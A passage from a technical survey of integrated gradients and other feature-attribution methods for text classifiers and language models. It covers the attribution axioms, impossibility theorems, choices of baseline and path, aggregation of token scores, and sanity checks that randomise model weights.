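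The bound is loose for text classifiers, because a review of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each has $d = 76{,}800$. The bound also assumes that models with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal scores, which integrated gradients does not guarantee. For example, the output of $0.01\sin(100(x_1 - x_2))$ stays between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, so changing either feature has little effect on the output. Yet the scores for the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ are 1 and $-1$, because the slopes have those values all along it. These scores satisfy completeness because they sum to zero, which is the difference in output between the two endpoints. For integrated gradients, near-agreement with gradient-times-input follows more directly from the formula, because if the slopes barely change along the line, their average is close to the slope at the input.

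The axioms thus determine the scores where features act separately but allow different scores where they interact. Extra axioms can determine those scores too, but each adds a judgement about what a fair division is. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, noting that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. They suggest using the more distinctive axioms to decide when integrated gradients is appropriate.

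The axioms rule out only some artefacts of the attribution method, so Sundararajan and colleagues went too far in concluding that the axiomatic approach rules them out. The axioms exclude some explanations for the odd score of "charles" in the question about Charles Oakley, such as a quirk in how the network was wired, but a different baseline could still have given the word a different score. If the network was responding to the combination "did charles", the original axioms also do not determine how much credit each word gets.

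## Theorems on what attribution scores cannot tell

Someone who sees a high score on "8/10" usually concludes something about the classifier, for instance that a lower rating would have made the prediction less positive. The axioms do not settle which of these conclusions are safe. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves that for many of them, a complete and linear method cannot be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method that averages over orders as Shapley–Shubik does, but fills in absent features with values from other examples.

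### A score as evidence in a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise a model's output. Let $H_1$ be the set of models for which it would, and $H_0$ the set for which it would not. The user sees only the attribution $\Phi(f, x)$ of the model $f$ at the input $x$, and answers "yes" with some probability $h(\Phi(f, x))$. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule $h$ by its worst cases:

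$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f,x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f,x)).$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of a correct "yes", and specificity is the guaranteed chance of a correct "no". A user who ignores the attribution and says "yes" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add to 1. The main theorem is that, under two assumptions, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a sum above 1.

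Three models with a single feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Model | Attribution | Slope at the input | Output at 1.1 | Output at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0 |
| $2x - x^2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0 |

With only one feature, completeness forces the score to be 1 for all three models. Yet a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first model, barely changes that of the second and lowers that of the third. Whatever rule the user follows, they see the same score for $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$, so they say "yes" with the same probability $q$ for both. The answer is right for $x$ with probability $q$ and for $3x - 2x^2$ with probability $1 - q$. So the sensitivity is at most $q$, the specificity is at most $1 - q$, and their sum is at most 1.

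The general proof works the same way. One fixes the model's behaviour near the input, then changes the function farther away until the difference between its outputs at the input and the baseline equals any chosen score. The two assumptions make this possible. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain such functions. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and ReLU networks can compute them. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. With many features, one can use models that add up a separate function of each feature, so that each score can be set independently.

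A corollary shows that the scores are also not guaranteed to do better than guessing at whether a model responds to a spurious feature, one that it ought to ignore. A large score does not show that the output varies with the feature near the input. For example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ can have a large score at an input above 1, even though it is flat for $x > 1$. A score of zero does not rule out that the model responds to the feature either, since $x - x^2$ has a score of 0 at the input 1, where its slope is −1.

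### Gradients and direct queries

Plain gradients, which are not complete, do better on these questions if the changes are small enough. How small depends on how sharply the model curves. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, then a change of size $\delta$ moves the output in the direction that the slope predicts whenever

$$\delta < \frac{2\,|f'(x)|}{M}.$$

For $3x - 2x^2$ at $x = 1$, the slope is −1 and $M = 4$, so the gradient correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for changes of less than one half. Lowering the feature from 1 raises the output at first, but the output returns to 1 when the feature reaches 0.5, then falls to 0 at the baseline. The gradient is negative because it describes small changes near $x = 1$, while the integrated gradient is positive because it describes the whole change between the baseline and $x = 1$.

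Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly, by changing a feature many times and looking at the outputs, rather than inferring the effect of a change from a score. They prove that this can answer such questions with a guaranteed error rate. In their example with ten features, it takes about 20,000 evaluations of the model, far more than the number of gradient steps that integrated gradients usually needs. Narrower questions need fewer queries. For a 100-token review, deleting each token in turn takes 100 extra runs, and deleting each pair takes 4,950.

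### Trained networks

The theorem is about worst cases. If training rarely produces a model like $3x - 2x^2$, a score could still be a decent guide in practice, though without a guarantee. The paper partly addresses this with an average-case result. For models drawn at random in a particular way, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. That error rate is high, but random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the scores may still carry some information.

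Experiments showed that the failure also occurs in trained networks, not only in functions contrived for a proof. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and checked how well attributions predicted the networks' responses to changes in their inputs. Varying the score threshold for a "yes" trades sensitivity for specificity and traces out a curve, which is a diagonal line for pure guessing. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients stayed close to the diagonal.

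None of the eight datasets contained text. It isn't obvious how the result would apply to text, because a word cannot change by a small amount as a pixel's brightness or an applicant's income can.

### Removing a token and replacing it

People looking for artefacts in text often ask what would happen if a token were absent. Removing a token moves the input towards the baseline, and the theorem is much weaker for changes in that direction. In all three models in the table, moving the feature to its baseline lowers the output by exactly 1, which matches its score. The score equals this drop whenever features act separately, so errors about removal come from interactions, as in the toy sentiment classifier.

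Deleting a word from a review shortens the text and shifts every later token to a new position, while moving the word's embedding to the baseline does neither. So even a score that perfectly predicts the effect of moving the embedding could mispredict the effect of deleting the word.

In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test on film reviews, replacing a rating with its opposite reversed far more predictions than removing it did. The opposite rating is neither close to the original nor, in general, on the line to the baseline, so integrated gradients need not reflect how the model behaves there. Suppose a single feature has baseline 0 and input 1, and the opposite rating is at −1. The models $x$ and $x^2$ both give the feature a score of 1, but replacing the input with −1 changes the first model's output from 1 to −1 and leaves the second's at 1. The argument behind the theorem therefore applies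 to replacements as well as to small changes, but here the plain gradient does not help, because it is positive in both models.

In an artefact search, how much this limitation matters depends on what the researcher infers from the scores. A high score on the rating "8" might be reasonable evidence that the rating contributed to the prediction compared with an empty reference, but it is poor evidence of what the classifier would do with a "3" in the same place. The researcher can test that by replacing the "8" with a "3" and running the classifier again.

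### Responses to the theorem

Later papers have mostly extended or reinterpreted the theorem instead of disputing it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, mistakenly summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both properties. The theorem is about what one can infer from the scores of methods that have both. Sarpong and Commey read it as showing that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. This is closer, since a user who cares about small changes can give up completeness and use gradients. However, a user who cares about replacements cannot get an answer by choosing between these axioms.

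*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes networks that attribute their predictions to groups of features, comes closest to a direct reply. It objects that Bilodeau and colleagues obtain their result from complicated functions with many linear pieces, and gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It argues that this failure is more surprising, and also more constructive because scores for groups can represent functions that scores for single features cannot. This seems a sensible direction for text. In "not bad", the first word reverses the meaning of the second, and a score for the pair avoids dividing the effect between them, although somebody still has to decide which tokens form a group.

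In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) focus on the model rather than the attribution method. They consider a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The prediction for one input rules out some functions in the class, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other inputs, it reduces the number of ways the model could label that sample.

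By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because such a function can have any slope at one point and still take any values at a finite number of other points. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative when the functions have limited slope and curvature, and SHAP becomes informative when the trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and extend the negative results to users who receive any finite number of explanations.

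This is consistent with the finding that gradients succeed at small scales, because how small a change must be depends on $M$, and a user who knows nothing about $M$ cannot tell whether a given change is small enough. A useful bound on curvature is seldom available for a large text classifier.

Günther and colleagues study a setting that fits a rejected loan applicant, who receives an explanation but cannot inspect the model. A researcher looking for artefacts, however, has access to the model and can test any suspicion by editing texts. Günther and colleagues accept that their results may matter little for debugging or exploring data, where an explanation only has to suggest what to look at next.

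In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue that a sound local method should give no importance to a feature that does not influence the output. They find that neither local Shapley values nor LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around the input, reliably identifies the features that matter locally. This holds even with exact computation and statistically independent features, so sampling error and correlated data, which are often blamed for odd attributions, cannot be the whole explanation.

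### Two older conflicts between desirable properties

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) showed the tension between completeness and local behaviour earlier and in a simpler form, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They consider piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks, whose slopes are constant within each linear piece. An attribution method has weak dependence on the input if its scores are also constant within each piece. They prove that no method giving one score per input feature can always satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. A linear function of $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters, the slopes and a constant, and $D$ scores that depend only on the piece cannot encode them all.

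Their example for integrated gradients has two features and a zero baseline. The output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At three points in the upper region, the scores are:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The more important feature changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$, although the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ at all three points. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. Their function is zero outside the two regions, so it has jumps that no ReLU network could reproduce, but the continuous function

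$$x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

gives the same scores at these points. In this version the features act separately, so each score equals the effect of removing its feature. At (1.5, 1.5), removing $x_2$ really does cost more than removing $x_1$. The scores look wrong only to someone who reads them as sensitivities.

Srinivas and Fleuret's own solution is to give scores to the network's internal constants, its biases, as well as to its inputs. For a ReLU network with biases $b$, the output is exactly

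$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

This method satisfies both properties without a baseline, but it gives part of the credit to things that are not in the input. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, it gives all the credit to the constant 1 outside the ReLU. Such credit is hard to show on a heat-map of a film review because it belongs to none of the words.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that, for some models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if it points people who want to change a decision about themselves in a direction that would help them enough, whenever a feasible change exists. It is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice.

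The quadratic model $x^2$ is enough to show this. Suppose a person can change $x$ by at most 2 and needs to raise the output by at least 1. Decreasing $x$ works when $x \le 0.75$, and increasing it works when $x \ge -0.75$, so the attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. A continuous attribution must then be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no direction even though either one would work.

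Integrated gradients can also point in the wrong direction. For $e^{-x^2}$ with baseline 0, its score is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative on both sides of zero. Someone far to the right who wants a lower output should move further right, but the score points left. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of possible directions instead of one. The result matters less for a search for artefacts, where the goal is not to change a review, but it is a reason not to treat a score as an instruction for editing the text.

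### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

All the results so far concern one fixed model. Another difficulty arises when someone treats one model's feature ranking as a fact about the data. Caraker and colleagues ask for a ranking with three properties. It is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained. It is complete if it orders every pair of features without ties, which is unrelated to the sense of completeness in which attributions add up to a total.

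To prove that no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful, suppose that two training runs produce one model with a higher score for $j$ and another with a higher score for $k$. A complete ranking must put either $j$ or $k$ first, say $j$. A stable ranking keeps $j$ first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second, where $k$ has the higher score.

Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer verifies proofs. Their formalization contains 305 theorems, and the central one assumes only that such a pair of models exists. The checking exposed two contradictions in the axioms they had first written for their quantitative results.

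Whether such models exist depends on the data and training. If two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores reversed. Collinear features, which rise and fall together, are nearly interchangeable, but correlation alone is not enough to produce such reversals. In a set of 50 tree-based models trained on breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 exchanged places in 48% of comparisons, while a pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance did so in only 2%. A real loan dataset had three groups of correlated features and no unstable pairs. The paper's subtitle, on impossibility under collinearity, is therefore somewhat too broad.

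Words that tend to appear together are the counterpart in text. Positive film reviews often contain both "great" and a high rating such as "8", so two classifiers trained with different random seeds might rely on different ones and still be equally accurate. However, a pretrained language model already represents the two differently, which may push every training run towards the same one.

Caraker and colleagues tested this on a small scale with DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, which they trained on film-review sentences with five random seeds. They compared neighbouring tokens in ten test sentences and counted a pair as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. They found that 14.5% of pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad". With only five models, however, a pair counts as unstable if just one model orders it differently. The rankings of whole sentences still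 agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. The scores measured how much attention each token received inside the network, so they provide little direct evidence about integrated gradients. Caraker and colleagues call the result suggestive and do not claim that the theorem extends to attention.

Their remedy is to train many models and average the size of each feature's SHAP values, which gives up completeness by allowing ties. On synthetic data, averages over 25 models disagreed less than 1% of the time. In the breast cancer data, the most unstable pair of features still flipped about 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. It stopped flipping with averages over 50, but only 50 models had been trained, so there was presumably no second average to compare.

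Averaging attribution scores across trained models can show what classifiers trained on IMDB tend to use, and a tie between "great" and "8/10" would be informative for that purpose. But the average can mislead about a particular classifier. If half of the models rely on the rating and half do not, the rating gets a moderate average score that describes none of them. Anyone deciding whether to deploy one of these models needs a ranking faithful to that model, even if the next training run would reverse it.

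## Computing integrated gradients on text: baselines, paths and token scores

Drawing a heat-map of a film review with integrated gradients requires choosing an output to explain, a baseline, a path from the baseline to the review, and a way to combine the hundreds of numbers for each token into one score. Many combinations of these choices satisfy the axioms, but they can produce different rankings of the words in the same review.

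### Which output to explain

When a classifier has two class scores, or logits, $s_+$ and $s_-$, the softmax probability of "positive" depends only on their difference:

$$F_+ = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_+ - s_-)}}.$$

A token that raises both logits equally does not affect the prediction, but it gets a positive score if we explain $s_+$ alone. Explaining $s_+ - s_-$ avoids this because, by linearity, each token's score is then its score for $s_+$ minus its score for $s_-$.

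Explaining the probability also avoids the problem, but it changes how much each part of the path contributes. Suppose the logit difference rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 10 at the review. The probability starts at 0.5 and passes 0.99 when the difference reaches 4.6, so nearly all of the attribution comes from the first 46% of the path, where the input least resembles the review. Explaining the logit difference would draw the attribution evenly from the whole path.

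### What to compare the review with

Each score contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. With a black image as the baseline, for example, black pixels get no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues deliberately left the start and end markers of a sentence unchanged in the baseline for their translation network. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, did the same with the special tokens of a text model, so that only words would receive scores.

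The baseline can also be another text, such as the review that Ross and colleagues' editor produced by changing "7/10" to "4/10". With this baseline, the "7" in the original review gets the whole change in output and the praise gets nothing. The attribution explains why the original is positive when the edited review is negative. With a blank baseline, the praise could get most of the credit, and the attribution explains why the original is more positive than a blank.

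There are several ways to represent a blank:

| Baseline | What replaces each word's embedding | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | It is not the embedding of any token. |
| Padding | The embedding of the token that fills up short texts | Models normally learn to skip padding, not to read it as a missing word. |
| Mask | The embedding of the token that hides words during pretraining | Few models have seen a text made only of masks. |
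| Mean | The average embedding of the vocabulary | It generally matches no token, and rare words count as much as common ones. |
| Distribution | The words of many sampled texts, with the scores averaged | It needs many more gradient calculations. |

With a distribution of baselines, a token automatically scores zero only if it matches the baseline in every sample. The scores add up to the model's output for the review minus its average output for the samples. However, the method pairs words by position, so it compares the fifth word of the review with the fifth word of each sampled text, whatever role that word plays.

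Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the model's output. They chose the zero vector for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. This suggests that a zero vector will have little effect, but it does not show that a network treats one as a missing word. In a two-class model, the baseline's probabilities also cannot both be near zero, because they add up to one.

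Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the requirement on the baseline's output because a blank input rarely gives a zero output. For example, an object detector given a black image still predicts boxes at particular coordinates. They would choose the baseline from the input alone and explain the difference $F(x) - F(x')$, whatever the value of $F(x')$. Completeness holds for every baseline, which supports their position. But they justify the black image by saying that people and models both treat pixel values as amounts above zero, and this reasoning does not apply to word embeddings.

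Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue instead that the baseline should be neutral for the network, so it must lie on the decision boundary, where the classes tie. Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, samples points on the boundary and selects one for each input. They want the sign of a feature's score to show whether raising or lowering that feature pushes the input towards a class.

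A tie is a sensible reference for the question "why positive rather than negative?", but the guidelines rest on experiments with synthetic data. In a text model, a point on the boundary may not correspond to any text. It could also differ from the review only by a tiny perturbation that fools the network. Sundararajan and colleagues warn against such baselines because the scores can then reflect peculiarities of the baseline. Choosing a new baseline for each review also makes scores harder to compare.

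Aghababaei and colleagues compared four of the blank baselines on text. Their model, based on RoBERTa, rates how strongly a text expresses agency, a focus on setting and achieving goals. Using about 4,700 tweets and sentences, some from IMDB, they measured how much the output changed when they removed the highest-scoring words or kept only those words. The mask baseline did slightly but consistently worse than the other three, which were about equal. They chose the zero baseline, partly because the model's output for it was usually closest to zero, which is the criterion that Cui and Fan reject.

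### Points on the path that are not text

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens occupies 50,000 points in the embedding space. Between its endpoints, the straight line from a baseline to the embedding of "great" generally passes through none of them. Integrated gradients moves all the words of a review along their lines at the same time, so halfway along the path the model receives the average of each word's embedding and its baseline.

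The words' scores therefore depend on how the model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data and that no user will enter.

In 2021 Sanyal and Ren proposed discretized integrated gradients, which searches the embedding space for nearby words and bends the path towards them. According to Aghababaei and colleagues, the method keeps completeness but requires a lot of computation, and it brought no consistent improvement on RoBERTa. One possible reason is that replacing each word of a sentence with a neighbouring word may not produce a natural sentence.

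Another variant, sequential integrated gradients, scores one word at a time, moving only that word from a baseline to its actual embedding and leaving the rest of the sentence intact. This keeps the surrounding text natural, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output. In tests by Aghababaei and colleagues, it took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 seconds for ordinary integrated gradients. It did better only on texts of up to about ten tokens, and only on the test that removes the top-scoring words.

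Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, adapt the path to the model. They found that for one image, the gradients stayed large along most of the straight path even where the output barely changed, which can give irrelevant pixels non-zero scores. Their method moves only the features with the smallest gradients at each step, for example the lowest 10%, until all features reach their input values. The scores still satisfy completeness.

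The guided path can hide a shortcut, as the toy sentiment classifier $0.2x_1 + 0.6x_1x_2$ shows. At the baseline $(0,0)$, the slope is 0.2 for praise ($x_1$) and 0 for the rating ($x_2$), so the path adds the rating first and gives it no credit, although the output depends on it. In a text model, the method can also move some entries of a word's embedding before others, producing points even less like words than those on the straight line.

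Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but average over baselines at random points along it. A gradient at fraction $\alpha$ of the way counts only for baselines that lie before it. With uniform sampling, the average is therefore a weighted integral:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

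This takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients and gives little weight to points near the original baseline. Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradients contain independent random noise, the variance of the scores falls to one third, and they confirm this on three toy functions with added noise.

However, the scores also shrink. For a linear model they fall by half, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its former size, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the score. The weighting also brings back part of the problem that integrated gradients was meant to solve. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the score drops from 1 to 0.25 because the output changes only in the first half of the path. The method should help most when the gradients near the input contain the useful information.

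The number of steps is easier to choose. Aghababaei and colleagues found that their word-removal results were nearly identical for any number from 50 to 1,000. The completeness check was more sensitive to the number of steps, and its error levelled off at around 300.

### From an embedding to one score per token

Integrated gradients gives a score to every entry of an embedding, so a token in a BERT-sized model has 768 of them. Three made-up tokens with two entries each show how the usual ways of combining these differ:

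| Token | Scores of its entries | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.32 |

The sum preserves completeness and the sign, so A counts for the prediction and C against it. The mean gives the same signs and ranking, but dividing by the number of entries makes the total too small by that factor. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is never negative. It gives A and C the same score and ranks B first, although B's entries cancel out.

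The norm also depends on the axes of the embedding space. Rotating them until the difference between a token and its baseline lies along a single axis, as in Apollo Research's argument, makes the norm equal the absolute value of the sum. For B, the norm would drop from 0.71 to zero. The sum is a dot product, so rotation doesn't change it, which makes it the better choice unless there is reason to treat the individual entries as meaningful.

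Tokens often also have to be combined into words. RoBERTa's tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three tokens, and Aghababaei and colleagues add their scores, which preserves the total. To make heat-maps easier to read, they also merge grammatically related words such as "not lazy", delete scores whose sign does not match the overall prediction, and hide punctuation and everything below the average score.

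Three psychologists then judged the highlights on 178 texts. They mostly found the relevant words highlighted, though about 20% of the texts had false alarms. But these judgements measure only how plausible the highlights look. The cleaned-up display would be a poor tool for finding artefacts, because it would hide any word that counted against the prediction, as well as an exclamation mark that the model had wrongly learned to rely on.

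### Large language models

For a large language model, the output to explain is usually the logit of a single next token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, argue that integrated gradients does poorly here because much of the path passes through inputs unlike those the model was trained on. In one of their examples, a Llama model predicts that a person is "liberal", and the plain gradient highlights the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients with a zero baseline attributes most of the prediction to the first few tokens of the text.

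To find the cause, they looked at the gradients at separate points along the path. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of meaning. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern came close to that of the plain gradient only near the actual input.

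Their use of the L2 norm may have made this worse. These models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. Near the zero vector, a small change can completely change a vector's direction, so gradients there can be very large. This part of the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so with a zero baseline it would largely cancel when the entries are summed, but it still increases the norm.

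Liu and colleagues also tested six language models on two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and the last word of a translation from German. They removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. One of the methods they compared was gradient-times-input. As Cui and Fan note, this is integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step, so the comparison isolates the effect of following the path. Some of the results, where higher is better, were:

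| Model and task | How tokens were removed | Random tokens | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, story | Zero vectors | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| | Padding | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, story | Zero vectors | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| | Padding | 0.54 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, story | Zero vectors | 0.42 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| | Padding | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
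| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zero vectors | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| | Padding | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Following the path clearly made the scores worse on the Llama model, whichever way the researchers removed tokens, but made no difference on Qwen. With zero vectors, integrated gradients did much worse on the smaller Gemma model and better on the larger one, but both differences disappeared when padding replaced the zero vectors. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models is therefore too broad. The test also used only 20 steps, which may be too few when the gradients near the baseline are so large. In addition, the norm can place tokens that lower the correct word's probability among the first to be removed.

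Another response is to train the model so that the baseline is a familiar input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to fill in masked tokens. Training masks a random proportion of the tokens in each block of text, from none to all. The model therefore learns to treat a fully masked text as containing no information, and Madsen and colleagues use such a text as the baseline for integrated gradients. To score each token, they sum the attributions over the entries of its embedding.

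This could also explain why the mask baseline did worst on RoBERTa. RoBERTa's pretraining hides only about 15% of tokens, so the model was not trained on sentences made up entirely of mask tokens.

Madsen and colleagues go too far, though, in describing the path as a series of states on which the model was trained. In training, each token is either masked or present, but the path blends the two, so only its endpoints resemble training inputs. Masking one token at a time and recording the change in the logit avoids these blended inputs. This takes one extra run of the model per token and measures exactly what Madsen and colleagues define as input attribution. Integrated gradients can give different scores even with an ideal baseline, as it does for the toy classifier, because words interact.

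### Comparing methods when the right answer is unknown

None of these experiments had a true attribution to compare the scores with. Cui and Fan propose judging methods by attribution error, the gap that the completeness check measures. They object to removal tests because these can give full credit to more than one input. For example, a child would not exist without either parent, so a removal test would give each parent all the credit.

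The objection is fair where features interact, but attribution error cannot replace removal tests. It measures the accuracy of the numerical integration but doesn't test whether the baseline and path are sensible. In Aghababaei and colleagues' comparison, the mask baseline had the lowest attribution error and the worst removal results. Cui and Fan also think extensive experiments would waste computing power, because they consider integrated gradients bound to be more precise than a single gradient. More steps bring the total attribution closer to $F(x) - F(x')$, but on the Llama model they made the token ranking worse.

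Removal tests measure how well a ranking predicts the effect of one kind of removal. The results for Gemma show how much the choice between zero vectors and padding can matter, and neither is the same as deleting a word from the text. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on "8/10" can at least compute the rating's attribution score with several baselines. If the rating ranks high with zero, padding and mask baselines, the evidence does not depend on one arbitrary baseline. All three attributions still rely on points between embeddings, so they could share the same error.

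## Tests that randomise the model or remove input features

Even when nobody knows the right attribution, researchers can sometimes predict how it should respond to a change. The scores should change if someone destroys what the model has learned, and stay the same if a change doesn't affect the model. Deleting high-scoring words should affect the output more than deleting other words. Researchers test attribution methods against these expectations, but a method can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

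### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that the heat-maps of some attribution methods look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. To find out which methods depend on the model at all, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat-maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared the heat-maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

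Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with GradCAM failed. Their heat-maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores was still similar to the original. When they ranked pixels by signed scores instead, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

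A linear model shows how both can happen. With a zero baseline, the integrated gradient of feature $i$ is $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value. For the input $(0, 0, 1, 10)$, trained weights of $(3, 1, 2, 1)$ give scores of $(0, 0, 2, 10)$, while random weights of $(-1, 2, 1, -1)$ give $(0, 0, 1, -10)$. The features rank in the same order by absolute score because the input values vary more in size than the weights, but the largest score changes sign.

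Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already made this point in *A Note about* (2018), their reply to an earlier workshop version of the work. They examined networks that classify handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in the pictures are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in any network, and the ties inflate the rank correlation. Among the remaining pixels, the correlation of absolute scores fell to about 0.4, roughly the same as when one picture is multiplied by two unrelated random vectors. When the signs were kept, it fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly added that this does not show that the scores are trustworthy, only that the experiment had not shown them to be untrustworthy.

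### How the task and the metric affect the result

The problem with images largely disappears in text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer. The median similarity between the integrated gradients before and after randomisation was close to zero. For images, integrated gradients responded clearly to randomisation only when they left out the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which makes the scores resemble the image.

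They attribute the difference to how token scores are calculated. An embedding has no visible outline to imprint on the scores, and when the scores of its entries are summed, positive and negative values tend to cancel. Using an L2 norm instead would prevent this cancellation, so it might bring back some of the problems seen with images. The text experiment was small, with detailed results averaged over ten samples, but it gives no reason to reject integrated gradients for text classifiers.

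Even a method that depends on the model can produce similar heat-maps for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. They built tasks in which the two networks' heat-maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, and only the photograph from a particular group of classes determined the label. The random network's heat-maps covered both photographs, while the trained network's covered only the relevant one. This held for both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test.

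Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the usual measure of similarity between heat-maps depends on their covariance, so maps of pure random noise get an almost perfect result. This favours methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers discard an input feature, the layers above cannot respond to it, whatever their weights, so a correct attribution must give the feature a score of zero both before and after randomisation. For instance, if the lower layers of a text classifier discard all punctuation, a comma should keep its zero score. Binder and colleagues found that even the outputs stayed correlated with the original ones after they randomised a layer in networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged.

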